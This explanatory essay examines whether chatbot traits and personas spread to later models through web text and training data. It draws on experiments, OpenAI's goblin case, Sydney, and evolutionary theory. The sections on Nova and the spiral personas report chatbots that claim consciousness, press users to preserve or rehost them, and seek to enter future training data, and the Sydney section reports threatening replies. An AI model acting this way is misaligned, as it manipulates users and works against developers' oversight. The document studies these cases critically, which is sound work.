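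The model trained on examples of bad behaviour behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary text before post-training, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Whatever the reason, one model can show a trait more strongly than another before post-training and less strongly after it.

The experiment trained only one model on each kind of text, and the error bars show variation between prompt formats, not between training runs. The documents were also unusually targeted, with an average of nearly 2,800 for each covered scenario and each type of behaviour. A phrase or tone that people happen to copy would not be the focus of so many documents.

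Timing also seems to matter. Adding the good documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of training before post-training, produced most of the benefit. Developers choose midtraining data more deliberately than web pages, so a trait in a company's own synthetic data may have more influence than the same amount of text from a crawl.

Post-training can also create a trait and pass it on without using text from the web. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to replies with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in ChatGPT's other replies.

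During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also became more common in replies that did not use the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then found many examples of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and believes that reusing model-written replies as training data helped spread them. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired the personality from that model.

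This example shows a trait passing from earlier to later models at one company. OpenAI's account does not include a comparison run without the reused replies, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from the text and how much from the original reward. That reward came from OpenAI's training system, not from readers who liked the goblins, and the habit could have been passed on without anyone quoting them.

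OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid talking about creatures. A habit can also disappear from a company's newer models while it is still common on the web, as happened with "delve" in OpenAI's models.

### From small experiments to trillions of tokens

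The fine-tuning experiments used far less text than pretraining does. Roe and colleagues mostly used fewer than a thousand texts per generation. If the passages that Guo and colleagues generated were as long as the original ones, each generation had at most 15 million tokens, about 1/400,000 of what Olmo 3 was pretrained on.

Small experiments could overstate how strongly models inherit a trait, because the trait appears throughout their training data. Every text in a bliss model's training set came from another bliss model, whereas a web corpus would mix such text with billions of unrelated pages. A pretrained model may also learn that mystical language belongs on certain kinds of website. It could then write such pages convincingly without using that tone in its replies as an assistant.

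They could also understate it, because traits were less stable in the smallest datasets and a real corpus might contain millions of examples of a common trait. Roe and colleagues saw diminishing returns when they used ten or a hundred times more examples, but caution that this may not hold for pretraining.

Tice and colleagues come closest to realistic conditions, but their intervention was much larger than the effect of a modest copying advantage. They added documents equal to about 1% of the training text. In the earlier example with 75% reference data, a copying advantage of 1.2 raised a trait's share of the corpus by 0.05 percentage points in one generation, from 1% to 1.05%.

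## Do chatbot personas that ask to be spread show the process at work?

Chatbot personas that ask users to spread them have produced a lot of text that is now on the web, but there is no good evidence that this text has made such personas more common in later models. They are still the example people most often give of selection through training data, partly because the argument is simple.

Douglas argues that a language model can play almost any character. The one a user gets depends on what she asks for, hints in the way she writes, and which characters the model can easily produce. Some users then post their conversations or write about them. The posts can enter the training data for later models, and people who read them may come to expect the same character from their own chatbots. Douglas concludes that this favours characters that are vocal, provocative and good at persisting.

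Suppose the publicity-seeking Nova and the secretive Stella from Douglas's comparison each appear in 1,000 chats. If 50 of Nova's users post something and only one of Stella's does, the next crawl could contain 50 times as much text about Nova. This would be a copying advantage, because the two personas were equally common in the model's output.

A persona can also spread through users' expectations alone. Someone who reads about Nova can coax ChatGPT into playing the character. Nova could become common this way without any change to the model, so a rise in cases does not show that training data caused the rise.

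### Sydney

Sydney was the internal name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became notorious for emotional and sometimes threatening replies. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) attributes the persona to an odd, very long set of instructions, and probably also to imperfect training and a badly chosen method of picking each token. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks, but users, bloggers and newspapers had already quoted it at length.

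Douglas reports that Sydney later turned up in Meta's Llama models. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, an essay written about a year and a half after Sydney appeared, adds that the most striking examples came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. It suggests three reasons: Meta had collected a great deal of web text, the model was large enough to retain details, and, as a base model, it had no post-training to hide the persona.

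Milička and Bednářová provide more systematic evidence. They had 12 models write children's fables about pairs of animals, most of them with a hidden meaning such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote 378 fables, for a total of 4,536. It wrote some with no special instructions, some with the original Bing instructions, and some with only the instruction "You are Sydney". The last prompt supplied little more than a name, so anything else Sydney-like had to come from training.

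The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of how it picked tokens. Milička and Bednářová found the same repetition in newer models that do not have this token-picking problem. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote as Sydney, it gave two animals matching lists of short confessions. But the researchers offer this as an illustration and did not count how often it happened. Because repeated phrases are also common in fables, a proper comparison would include fables the same models wrote without the Sydney instruction.

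Sydney is fairly good evidence that a much-quoted persona can reach later models. However, those models seem to have inherited mainly the ability to play Sydney on request. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* compares this to a model's knowledge of Joe Biden or the Easter Bunny. A model that can imitate Sherlock Holmes does not usually answer questions about tax as Holmes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the original Bing instructions, it wrote that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

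The trait has spread in the relevant sense only if models behave more like Sydney when nobody asks them to. The essay mentions anecdotal reports of this in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. It also predicted that Sydney would be stronger in Llama 4, which could learn from text in screenshots. In other companies' post-trained models, it predicted, the persona would be so hard to bring out that people would attribute it to the prompt. They might often be right, because a sufficiently elaborate prompt can bring out almost any character.

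The Sydney persona does not support the lineage claim either. It came from Microsoft's chatbot and reappeared in Meta's models, with no obvious benefit to Microsoft.

### Nova

In *Going Nova*, the blogger Zvi (2025) relays Tyler Alterman's detailed account of a Nova case. Alterman's relative, whom he calls Bob, had been talking to ChatGPT for a week. The chatbot had begun to call itself Nova, claimed to be conscious, and told Bob that it would cease to exist if the chat were lost. Bob introduced it to several friends. It then asked to speak to Alterman, saying that he might know people who could host it somewhere safer.

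Alterman got ChatGPT to drop the persona by telling it to leave its role. When Bob objected that this might destroy Nova, the persona came back. Alterman then had the chatbot switch between several characters, which convinced Bob that Nova was just one of them.

This is a clear example of a persona leading a user to involve other people, and it shows that people can spread text about a persona without approving of it. Alterman wrote his account as a warning and compared such personas to tapeworms, but it put more of Nova's words on the web.

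It is less clear how common Nova was. One commenter on Zvi's post suspected that parts of the story were embellished, and another asked what evidence there was that this happened often or that the name was usually Nova. A third asked various models to name themselves. GPT-4o usually chose Nova, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it all five times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always chose Sage, and GPT-4.5 never chose Nova.

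Models could have picked up the names Nova and Sage from discussions of OpenAI's text-to-speech voices, which included both, rather than from earlier personas. In *Going Nova*, Zvi thought the persona had arisen with very little selection pressure, as a kind of improvisation to match what the user seemed to want, but expected selection to matter for future versions.

### The spiral personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes a much larger set of cases. Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She called the characters "spiral personas" because many of them wrote about spirals, along with recursion and awakening.

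Typically, a user announced that ChatGPT had "awakened", and posts by or about the persona soon replaced those on the account's earlier interests. Perhaps 30% of the accounts were new. The posts included short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, longer files for restoring one particular persona, appeals for AI rights, and long mystical essays. According to Lopez, an explicit purpose of many of the essays was to get these ideas into the training data of the next generation of models.

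Almost all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. The dates below come from Lopez, except for the model's return and final retirement, which Fortune (2026) also covered.

| Date | GPT-4o | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Released | Almost none until January 2025 |
| 27 March 2025 | Updated | A small number of cases since January |
| Early April 2025 | | Sudden surge |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT begins to remember past chats | Surge already under way |
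| 7 August 2025 | Retired, then restored within days for paying users | Noticeable cooling |
| February 2026 | Retired again | |

Lopez considers the March update the most likely trigger. The memory feature, which users often credited, arrived slightly too late to have started the surge. The update that many people blamed, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering, came even later, in late April.

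### A surge without new training data

The timing does not fit corpus feedback. Text usually takes many months to get from the web into a released model, but this surge began within days of an update. Even if the update involved further training, that training cannot have included posts that people had not yet written.

Models from other companies also wrote about spirals. One commenter on Lopez's post pointed out that these models' training data ended before the surge, so they can't have learned the theme from these users either. They might have learned it from older text. In another comment, Jan Kulveit suggested that spiral personas descend from a mixture of earlier cases, including Sydney and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers declared conscious. But similar models may just drift towards similar themes, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a resemblance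 between two personas.

Personas can spread much faster through copied prompts than through training. A user pastes someone else's prompt into her chatbot, the persona appears and writes a new prompt, and she posts that one for others to use. The cycle could take an afternoon. When Lopez tried a few of these prompts on GPT-5, about half produced a similar persona. ChatGPT's memory could then carry the persona from one chat to the next without changing the model's weights.

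The prompts may not even transmit much information. One commenter on Lopez's post suggested a comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already misfold. Similarly, a prompt may only set off a tendency the model already has.

An informal test from the same discussion fits this idea. A commenter gave two models text from a program that generates New Age nonsense, and both replied with more mystical writing, although the text described no persona. Scrambled passages from two mystical books did not have this effect, so the prompt apparently needs to be somewhat coherent. If very different prompts produce the same character, that character depends mostly on the model, and a successful prompt passes on few traits of its own.

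### What the survey leaves out

Lopez found her cases through users' posts, so her sample contains no users who kept their personas to themselves. It also has no comparison group of people with other kinds of persona. Measuring a copying advantage requires both groups.

Suppose spiral personas appeared to 10,000 users and 500 of them posted about it, while ordinary companion personas appeared to a million users and 50,000 posted. Both groups would have posted at the same 5% rate, so the spiral personas would have no copying advantage. But someone searching forums about AI consciousness would mostly find posts about spiral personas and might conclude that they were unusually good at getting people to post.

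Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in total, though she was not at all confident in that figure. Even 10,000 would be only one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users. If 10,000 people each posted 100 texts of 500 tokens, they would add 500 million tokens to the web. That is about 0.008% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The documents that Tice and colleagues added to their models' training data made up a share about 120 times as large.

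The posts could matter more than this suggests if they make up a large part of the text in which chatbots describe themselves. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives an example of very little text having an effect. In 2024, academics invented an eye condition and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later described the condition as real. But hardly any other text would have mentioned the invented condition, whereas posts from a persona are mixed in with everything people have written about AI assistants. The chatbots could also have found the papers by searching the web rather than through training.

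Even if later models train on the spiral posts, the personas may not grow stronger. In Roe and colleagues' study, the mystical "bliss" trait mostly persisted or faded when models trained on their predecessors' text.

Readers do not seem to have copied the posts much. In the comments, Lopez noted that many of the forums had about ten subscribers, usually only the founder posted, and posts received one vote or none. Users were absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anyone else's. A filter like the one for WebText, which required at least three karma, would have excluded most of this material. The text reached the web because a small number of people posted a lot of it, which is closer to migration than to selection.

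### Hosts or advocates?

One commenter objected that the users probably posted because they believed the personas were conscious beings in trouble and wanted to help them. On this view, the users had chosen, possibly misguidedly, to advocate for the personas, and calling the users hosts was misleading. The commenter compared the survey to an account of Christianity that describes the Bible as a text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe.

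Another commenter replied that how an idea spreads can be studied separately from whether it is true. Lopez answered that people can act out of altruism and still spread something that harms them. She also thought many users were motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged.

Selection can still occur when people advocate for a persona willingly, because they are still copying its text. But the objection does leave it unclear which trait they respond to. If they post because they believe a persona is conscious, one that claims to be conscious but never asks for publicity might spread just as well. Douglas's comparison between Nova and Stella cannot settle this, because Stella both denies being conscious and asks for secrecy, and either difference could explain why fewer people would write about it. It would be more useful to compare Nova with a persona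 that claims to be conscious but makes no request about publicity.

### Personas as parasites

Lopez called a persona parasitic if it both spread and harmed its user. *Persona Parasitology* extends the comparison and uses it to make predictions. It argues that the persona is more like a symptom than a parasite, and that the underlying pattern of information is what replicates. This pattern can exist in models, people and posted text, and like a virus, it needs a host to copy itself. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads.

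The predictions depend on a trade-off in the biology of parasites. A parasite can spread more by taking more from its host, unless it disables the host before it can spread. A persona that depends on months of conversation with one user should therefore be fairly harmless, because it could not survive if the user broke down. A pattern that spreads through training data needs the user only until the text is online, so harming the user reduces its spread much less.

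*Persona Parasitology* predicts that these different routes will produce different strains. Some would suit lasting relationships and others Reddit or Discord, and they would appeal to different kinds of people. If the personas still had the same behaviour, imagery and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The essay says this test is weaker if few people are affected, because there may have been too few rounds of copying for strains to diverge. Training is an especially slow route because each round requires a new model.

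It makes three further predictions:

- Behaviour that helps a pattern move between models, such as asking for AI rights or seeking continuity, should persist, while decorative features such as spirals should change.
- If developers try to suppress the personas, subtler versions should appear within months.
- Cases should increasingly be either nearly harmless or very harmful, with fewer in between.

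The essay also lists reasons why the comparison with parasites could fail. Patterns of text can mix far more freely than a parasite's genes, and language models can reason about how to spread a message. Developers can also retrain or retire the models the personas depend on. One commenter argued that the personas do not evolve by natural selection at all, because training shapes them directly.

### What has happened since

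The little evidence available by October 2026 pointed towards uniformity. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) reports that communities interested in AI consciousness have converged on themes such as recursion, awakening and hidden patterns, with images of mirrors and portals. This is weak evidence against there being distinct strains and against the prediction that decorative features would change. But the description is brief and draws on a 2024 article, which predates the surge, so it is a poor guide to what changed afterwards.

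Uniformity is also an imperfect test of selection. *Persona Parasitology* predicts variety because different routes should favour different traits. But in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, which assumes that everyone has the same tastes, selection makes outputs more alike. Even without selection, the personas could have stayed similar because the models share a tendency towards these themes.

The retirement of GPT-4o may be more informative. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* observed that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once the model was gone, and concluded that the behaviour came from simple patterns in GPT-4o's own training. If this observation, which is an impression rather than a count, is right, the prompts and essays were not enough to sustain the phenomenon at that scale, even though people could still copy them into other models. The decline would not rule out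 a later effect through training data, and other developers may have trained their models to avoid such personas.

Protests by GPT-4o's users in August 2025 kept the model in service for about six more months. Fortune reports that after the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep it available to paying users and to watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. Users' attachment to a model can evidently delay its retirement, but that is different from increasing its influence on later models. Many of the protesters may also have had nothing to do with spiral personas.

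Before the final retirement, some users moved their AI companions to Anthropic's Claude. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes one who connected Claude to a separate voice generator so the companion would still have its own voice. These users recreated personas from OpenAI's model in Claude without retraining, and any commercial benefit went to OpenAI's competitor.

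## Is a difference in copying a heritable difference in fitness?

A phrase that people copy more than competing phrases can have a heritable advantage in fitness, but the model line that produced it usually gains none. Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies an entity leaves, and a phrase, a persona and a model line leave different kinds of offspring.

### The conditions for natural selection

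In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich start from three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), and those with different features must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

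A plant that grows tall because its seed fell on rich soil may leave more seeds than its neighbours. If those seeds fall on ordinary ground, the plants that grow from them will be no taller than usual and will leave no more seeds, so the tall plant's advantage is not heritable.

The conditions do not require genes. According to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, people who believe that culture evolves in a Darwinian way hold that social learning can meet the condition of heredity. On this view, the person from whom someone learns a norm is their "cultural parent". The conditions also allow deliberate choice. For example, dog breeding meets all three when breeders allow only gentle dogs to have puppies.

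Because so many processes meet these conditions, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished populations that are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones, with many degrees in between (*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, 2009). In a paradigm case, copying is accurate but not perfect, a small change in an organism usually makes a small difference to its success, and certain cells specialise in reproduction. Success also depends more on the individual's own features than on its circumstances.

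Boudry and Friederich give several marginal examples. Slime moulds have no clear divide between generations, empires grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves without variation. They add that evolution is less Darwinian when traits often pass between separate lineages or when intelligent agents direct it.

### A phrase, a persona and a model line

| Entity | Parent | Offspring | Fitness |
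|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | An occurrence that a person or model learns from | A later occurrence that results from it | Expected number of later occurrences |
| Persona | The character's appearance in one chat | An appearance in another chat that results from it | Expected number of later appearances |
| Model line | One version of a model | The next version from the same developer | Expected number of new versions |

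Phrases meet Lewontin's conditions most easily. A phrase has alternatives with much the same meaning, people and models often repeat it exactly, and some phrases are copied more than others. When a blogger quotes a chatbot's reply, the parent is obvious. It is less obvious in training, because a model learns a phrase from all its occurrences together, but we can still calculate the average number of offspring per occurrence. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and later models write it 5,000 times as a result, each occurrence has left five offspring on average.

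A phrase that meets the conditions can still be a marginal case. A phrase that spreads only because its chatbot has ten times as many users as a rival is like the plant on rich soil, because the copies that users post on forums don't have the chatbot's reach. Han suggests that models supply the volume of words and people select among them. If so, many typical chatbot words would be marginal cases for the same reason.

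Heredity is the condition that personas may not meet. Suppose one persona talks about spirals and another talks about oceans, but prompts from both produce spiral personas in other people's chatbots. The parents differ but their offspring do not, so heritability is zero. The comparison of personas with parasites works as an account of evolution only if heritability is above zero.

A line of models has strong heredity, but little of it depends on text that people copy. A company's new model can resemble the last one because the same team built both with much the same code, private data and raters. The old model's millions of chats with users are a bit like the cells of a body, most of which never contribute directly to the next generation.

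Offspring are also hard to count. If every model trained on a line's text counted as its offspring, all well-known lines would have almost the same number, because all developers can crawl the same web. To find a difference in fitness between lines, we have to count new versions within each line or measure how much each line's text influences the models trained on it.

### Is the model or the trait the replicator?

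In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that whole organisms are too short-lived for selection to preserve. Sexual reproduction breaks up each individual's combination of genes, but a stretch of DNA can persist as copies for many generations. Dawkins called anything that leaves copies of itself a replicator, and he called the organism a vehicle, which carries replicators and interacts with the world. He also coined the word "meme" for a replicator in culture, such as a tune or a belief.

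The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that natural selection already acts on language models. Developers have derived many variants from a few base models, and a modified copy keeps most of its parent's traits unless further training overwrites them. Developers also choose which models to copy, so the most popular ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have millions of downloads while others have none.

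The essay argues that models can evolve even though they depend on people to reproduce, just as viruses evolve even though they depend on their hosts. It also argues that the replicator is the set of traits and patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy a model, not the whole model.

This argument is strong for models that developers download and modify, because the parent and offspring are easy to identify and the offspring starts with its parent's weights. It is weaker for corpus feedback, because a model pretrained from scratch inherits no weights from the models whose text it is trained on. The essay suggests that traits could spread through posted text by subliminal learning, but subliminal learning usually requires a shared base model.

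If traits pass between models through text, the replicator has to be something text can carry, such as a phrase or a tone. Any model that learns it, including a competitor's, can then be its vehicle. When Grok cited OpenAI's use case policy, it produced another copy of a recognisable piece of ChatGPT's text, but OpenAI's model line gained no offspring.

Boudry and Friederich warn that talk of selfish replicators can add little when someone is choosing on purpose. It is simpler to say that breeders like floppy ears than to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears. The replicator view is more useful when readers pick up a word without noticing. When a developer deliberately trains a word out of a model, the developer's reasons explain more.

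### Copying and reconstruction

A trait may persist without anyone copying it faithfully, even when no one directs the process. This is the main point of *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014), which gives the example of a student who sees a spelling mistake on the board and writes the word correctly in her notes. If she had simply copied the word, the mistake would have spread like a mutation. Instead, she reconstructed it from what she already knew, as most of her classmates would.

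Learning a language involves both imitation and reconstruction. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but has to work out from examples that the word covers all dogs, not only the neighbour's terrier. When many people reconstruct something in the same way, their versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors. So a tradition can be stable even if each act of transmission is inaccurate. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that culture spreads largely through processes such as argument and selective trust, which may not serve to reproduce ideas faithfully.

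Models also reconstruct text. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, "wringed" replaced "wrung" because the models applied the regular pattern for English verbs to a rare verb.

Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, describe what may be an attractor in stories. They had a chain of 50 language-model agents each rewrite the previous agent's story. The stories stayed within a narrow range of meanings from about the 14th to the 41st step, and the word "magic" survived almost throughout. Perez and colleagues present this single chain as a preliminary result, and the models passed stories on through prompts, without retraining.

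Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction. They call a population evolutionary if the current frequencies of its types largely explain the later ones. It is also selectional if its members reproduce with variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Corpus feedback easily fits the broader description, because the words in today's corpus affect those in tomorrow's. But a trait can become more common in the corpus without selection if models tend to add it when they reconstruct text.

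Attraction is not a rival cause to selection. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that attractors describe what happens and still need to be explained, for example by human psychology or a feature of the environment. For "wringed", the explanation would be how models learn rare words.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two ways in which a trait can become more common:

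*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each parent, and *w* is that parent's number of offspring. A bar over a letter means the average for all parents, so *w̄* is the average number of offspring. On the left, Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average trait value from one generation to the next.

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Biologists usually call the covariance the selection term.

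The remaining term, called the transmission term, covers differences between parents and their own offspring, including any changes due to reconstruction. For each parent, Δ*z* is the average trait of its offspring minus its own. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

In an invented example from Claidière and colleagues, the two terms work against each other. English speakers borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use of "dar-ta" leads to five more uses of "dar-ta" and, because some listeners adjust the word to fit English, four of "day-ta". Each use of "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Claidière and colleagues calculate that the mixture settles at 14% "dar-ta" and 86% "day-ta".

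If we count both pronunciations as offspring, "dar-ta" has nine and "day-ta" has only 5.1, so the selection term favours "dar-ta". The transmission term favours "day-ta", because nearly half the offspring of "dar-ta" switch to it. The two terms cancel out when 14% of people say "dar-ta", so most people end up saying "day-ta" even though it has fewer offspring.

The equation is true of any population by definition, so it cannot show what caused a covariance. It also does not specify what counts as a parent, and for model-written text that choice can change the answer.

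### Two model lines that share the web

In a hypothetical example, two model lines, A and B, publish the same amount of text. A shows a certain trait in 40% of its outputs and B in 10%, and people copy A's text twice as often as B's.

For every 100 outputs from each line, the web gains 200 texts from A, of which 80 have the trait, and 100 texts from B, of which 10 have it. The trait's share on the shared web is therefore 90 out of 300, or 30%, compared with an average of 25% for the two lines.

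If both developers train their next model only on this shared web, and the models learn its frequencies exactly, each successor shows the trait in 30% of its outputs. The trait has spread, but the lines no longer differ in how often they show it. If each developer instead takes 20% of its training data from its own previous model and the rest from the web, A's successor shows the trait in 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40%, or 32%, of its outputs, and B's in 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%.

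| | Line A | Line B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current models | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Successors trained only on the shared web | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Successors with 20% of their data from their own predecessor | 32% | 26% | 6 points |

A fifth of the difference remains in the next generation, because a fifth of the data is not shared. In general, if each developer takes a share *s* of the data from its own predecessor, the difference in the next generation is *s* times the current one. In this example *s* is also the heritability of the trait between lines, because it measures how far a difference between the parents predicts a difference between their offspring.

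The Price equation gives different results for texts and for model lines. If we treat each text as a parent and its copies as its offspring, texts with the trait leave an average of 1.8 copies and the others leave 1.4. The copies keep the trait, so the selection term accounts for the whole rise from 25% to 30%.

If each model is a parent and the next version in its line is its only offspring, both lines have the same fitness and the selection term is zero. If both lines are trained only on the shared web, A's line falls by 10 points and B's rises by 20. The trait's average still rises by five points, but the whole rise now comes from the transmission term, because both lines are trained on A's text.

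A third way to count is to treat both old models as parents of each successor, in proportion to how much of its training text each supplied. A supplied two thirds of the web text, so it would have twice the fitness of B, and the selection term would again account for the whole rise. This is a reasonable measure of influence, but part of A's fitness would then come from making a competitor's model more like A, which is an odd advantage for the company that makes A.

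Even the result for texts does not show that people liked the trait. They copied all of A's text twice as often, whether or not it had the trait, perhaps because A was more famous. Texts with the trait did better only because most of them came from A. This would be selection *of* the trait without selection *for* it, as when a harmless gene becomes common because it is near a useful one.

If people prefer A's text and each developer keeps using 20% of its own, the trait's share on the web stays at 30% in every later generation, while the difference between the lines shrinks from 30 points to 6, then 1.2, then 0.24. If people instead copied any text with the trait twice as often, whichever line wrote it, and both lines trained only on the web, the trait's share would rise from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73%. The trait would be taking over even though the lines would be identical from the first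 successors onwards.

### Who benefits from the changed web?

In 1982 Dawkins introduced the term "extended phenotype" for adaptations that lie outside an organism's body. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, an introduction to that theory by its supporters, uses beaver dams to explain his strict test for what counts as one. A dam qualifies because genes for building dams spread when the dams benefit the beavers that carry those genes. If a change to the environment does not help the genes that caused it, Dawkins regards the change as a by-product.

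Line A fails this test in both versions of the example. When each developer trains partly on its own text, the shared web contributes 24 percentage points of the trait to each successor. The six-point difference between them comes entirely from the text each developer kept for itself. A has changed the web, but that change affects both successors equally. These numbers also don't measure whether the trait is useful.

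Supporters of niche construction accept that by-products differ from adaptations but still consider them important. Some desert snails produce tonnes of soil by eating lichens that live inside rocks. Many species in that desert depend on the soil, whether or not making it benefits the snails. In lakes and seas, several species stir up the same sediment and so change the conditions in which they all evolve.

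Lewontin expressed the underlying idea in a pair of equations:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

*O* stands for the organisms, *E* for their environment and *t* for time. In the first equation, how organisms change depends on both the organisms and their environment. In the second, how the environment changes also depends on both. In the view Lewontin was criticising, the second equation would contain only *E*, as if the environment changed by itself.

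For corpus feedback, *O* would be the models and *E* the web. A's text changes the web, and the web then changes both lines. A's text can also affect which text people copy later, for example if readers tire of the trait or developers use A's replies to train a quality filter. In the example, B's successor went from 10% to 26% without any change in B's habits, which is a large effect even if it gives A no advantage.

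These two views apply to different questions. We need Dawkins's test to find out whether a line has evolved to put quotable text on the web. To predict what the next models will be like, we also need to know about by-products and text from every other line.

By-products can sometimes spread along with the organisms that make them. *What's new about niche construction theory?* describes a model in which organisms breed and settle close to where they were born. Organisms that change their surroundings therefore tend to live in the changed places, as do their offspring. If another gene does well in those places, the habit of changing them can spread with it. The web has much less of this local structure, because any crawler can reach a public page from anywhere.

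A developer can create such structure by reusing its own models' text. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside structures and cultural practices can impose heritable differences in fitness on a population that would otherwise lack them. Training each version partly on the last one's outputs would be such a practice, at least in making differences heritable. OpenAI's reuse of replies that mentioned goblins may be a real example, though it did not depend on readers.

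Names are another possible route. A page about how Claude behaves can enter anyone's training data, but a model that has learned to call itself Claude may draw on it more than a model with another name. Text about a named chatbot could therefore have the most effect on later models in that chatbot's line. The strength of this effect is uncertain, and Grok's reference to OpenAI's policy is a counterexample.

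### When models train on each other's outputs

In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) report an experiment in which sharing text between models had both benefits and drawbacks. Each of two models started with some human-written data that the other never saw, science questions for one and school mathematics problems for the other. In each generation, both models added equal amounts of new text to a common pool, and the team trained both models further.

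In the main condition, half of each model's training data came from the pool. The other half was the original human data, split equally between books that both models used and that model's private set. Vu and colleagues chose this mixture because the published histories of models such as Llama and GPT suggest that developers reuse old data and add newly collected text.

The table gives results for a version of Llama with a billion parameters. The numbers are prediction errors, so lower is better.

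| Condition | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| After 15 generations, nothing from the pool | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| After 15 generations, half from the pool | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| After 15 generations, everything from the pool | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When half the data came from the pool, each model became much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. When all the data came from the pool, the maths model got considerably worse at maths. Experiments with three models and with a larger Llama gave similar results.

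A developer's private data may therefore not stay an exclusive advantage. Vu and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model (linear regression), that information from one participant's private data can reach the others through the text that participants publish. In some conditions, a participant learns the right answer even though its own data could not have provided it.

The models also became more alike when half the data came from the pool. Vu and colleagues converted the models' answers into lists of numbers and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. For science prompts, the similarity between the two Llama models rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the pool but fell to 0.70 without it. For maths prompts, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with the pool but fell to 0.79 without it.

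The example of lines A and B predicts this convergence, although part of it may have a simpler cause. Two models that have learned to solve the same maths problems will give more similar answers. A trait with no right answer, such as tone of voice, would be a cleaner test.

The conditions favoured sharing because both models began from the same base model and wrote their text in response to prompts from the science and maths sets, so the pool was full of relevant examples. The web would contain far more unrelated text, but its openness may help models converge. In small simulations by Perez and colleagues, ten agents passed stories to each other for ten rounds, and the stories became alike faster when all the agents could read each other's stories than when they formed a circle or separate groups.

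Vu and colleagues did not test a copying advantage, because each model supplied the same share of the pool. If one model had supplied two thirds of the pool, we could have seen whether the other moved further towards that model, and whether any difference between the two lasted.

### Who decides how many versions a line has?

So far each line has had one new version. Suppose instead that A's developer releases two new versions because A is popular, while B's developer releases one. If each new model gets 20% of its data from its own predecessor, the three models show the trait 32%, 32% and 26% of the time. The average has risen from 25% to 30%, and the selection term for model lines now accounts for all of the increase. A copied trait could contribute to this increase if it made the line popular, but the cause would be the popularity, and the effect would occur even if no copied text entered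 the training data.

Boudry and Friederich stress that developers decide which models to build, approve and release, much as breeders control the reproduction of domesticated animals. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. Domestication still meets Lewontin's conditions, but the breeder's wishes determine which traits spread. Breeders may even select for aggression, as with some fighting dogs, so a domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe.

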